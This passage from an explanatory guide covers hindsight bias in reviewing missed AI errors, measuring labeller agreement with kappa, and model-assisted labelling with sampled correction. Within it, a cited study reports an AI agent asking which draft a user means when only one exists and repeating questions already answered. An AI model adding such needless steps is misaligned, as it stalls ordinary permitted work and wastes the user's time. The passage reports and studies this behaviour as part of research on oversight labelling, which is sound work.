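Labellers usually know the outcome, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes investigations in 1947 that blamed military air crashes on pilots. The investigators could show that the aircraft was flyable and that the pilot had the necessary information, and the pilot was the person closest to the crash who could have acted differently. Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots read instruments and worked the controls, and found systematic reasons for their mistakes.

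The NTSB also writes that the Royal Majesty's second officer "should have" become concerned when the buoy didn't appear, for instance, and again when the lookouts reported red lights. But it judged an earlier warning by what he believed at the time. Two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat had radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was. The NTSB thought it reasonable that he didn't respond, partly because the call conveyed no urgency.

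Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reconstruct the whole Royal Majesty accident from the crew's point of view. They argue that automation creates new ways to go wrong and delays the chance to notice an error. The ship's loose cable had no visible consequence for more than a day.

An organisation can reduce hindsight bias by asking several competent people to review the case with only the information the original reviewer had, mixed in with other cases in which the AI was right. If nine out of ten also accept the wrong output, the evidence against it was probably weaker than it looks now. Another group can review the same case without the AI's output to provide a baseline for question 5.

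### Agreement between labellers

Two labellers can agree often by luck, especially when one label is very common. If each independently calls a random 5% of approvals failures, they will agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore use kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the copilot trial, three doctors judged whether each diagnosis was correct without knowing whether the consulting doctor had seen the copilot's suggestion. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was about 0.90. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

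*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports similar figures for an AI agent's mistakes. The agent handles simple requests, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam. The mistake studied is asking which draft the user means when there is only one. The overseer that labels these mistakes is a fixed rule that is given the right answer in advance. In two studies of 60 episodes each, people then checked the rule's verdicts on whether a supervisor should step in.

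| Comparison | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Independent annotator and rule | 0.900 | 0.921 |
| First author and rule | 0.933 | 1.0 |
| Independent annotator and first author | 0.967 | Not reported |

In the first study, the independent annotator and the rule chose the same type of intervention in 28 of the 30 cases where both would have intervened. The independent annotator's figures deserve more weight because the first author could see episode codes that contained the right answer during that study, though the author reports not having noticed. The 0.921 figure was 0.791 before the annotator corrected three wrong key presses, so a few labels can change the result considerably in a sample of 60.

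The doctors and the annotators judged whether an output was right or whether someone should intervene. They weren't asked why a reviewer had missed an error, so their high kappas mainly support confidence in answers to question 1. Agreement would probably be lower for the full set of questions. If two labellers agreed 90% of the time on each of six questions, and agreement on each question were independent of the others, they would give the same six answers in only 53% of cases. Calculating kappa separately for each question would show which questions need clearer instructions.

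Labellers can also agree and still be wrong. Two people who treat every accepted error as automation bias would give all 29 matches in the copilot trial the same label, although the advice probably caused only about eight of them.

Agreeing on what happened also does not settle what to fix. Zavattari and colleagues found that agents often repeated a question that the user had already answered. In the two models they tested further, this stopped completely once the agent could see its own earlier question. Later, further training made one of those models repeat questions even though it could see them. The same behaviour had two causes, and a label that described only the behaviour would not have distinguished them.

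### Labels assigned by models

A company with thousands of approvals to label may want a language model to do it. Zavattari and colleagues calculated their kappas using a fixed rule with the right answers built in, so the kappas don't show that a language model would work. They leave labelling by a language model to future work.

Ordinary software can answer parts of some questions, such as whether a reviewer opened a file. A model could help with written explanations, as long as it has to quote the log entry behind each answer and can choose "insufficient evidence". People should then label a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

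Suppose a model labels 300 of 1,000 missed errors as automation bias. People check 100 of those 300 and confirm 60. They also check 100 of the other 700 and find ten that the model should have labelled as automation bias. The corrected total is 300 × 0.60 + 700 × 0.10 = 250. The model's total was only 50 too high, even though 40% of its automation bias labels were wrong. The company could use the corrected total to decide which remedy to try first, but it shouldn't use the model's labels to discipline anyone.
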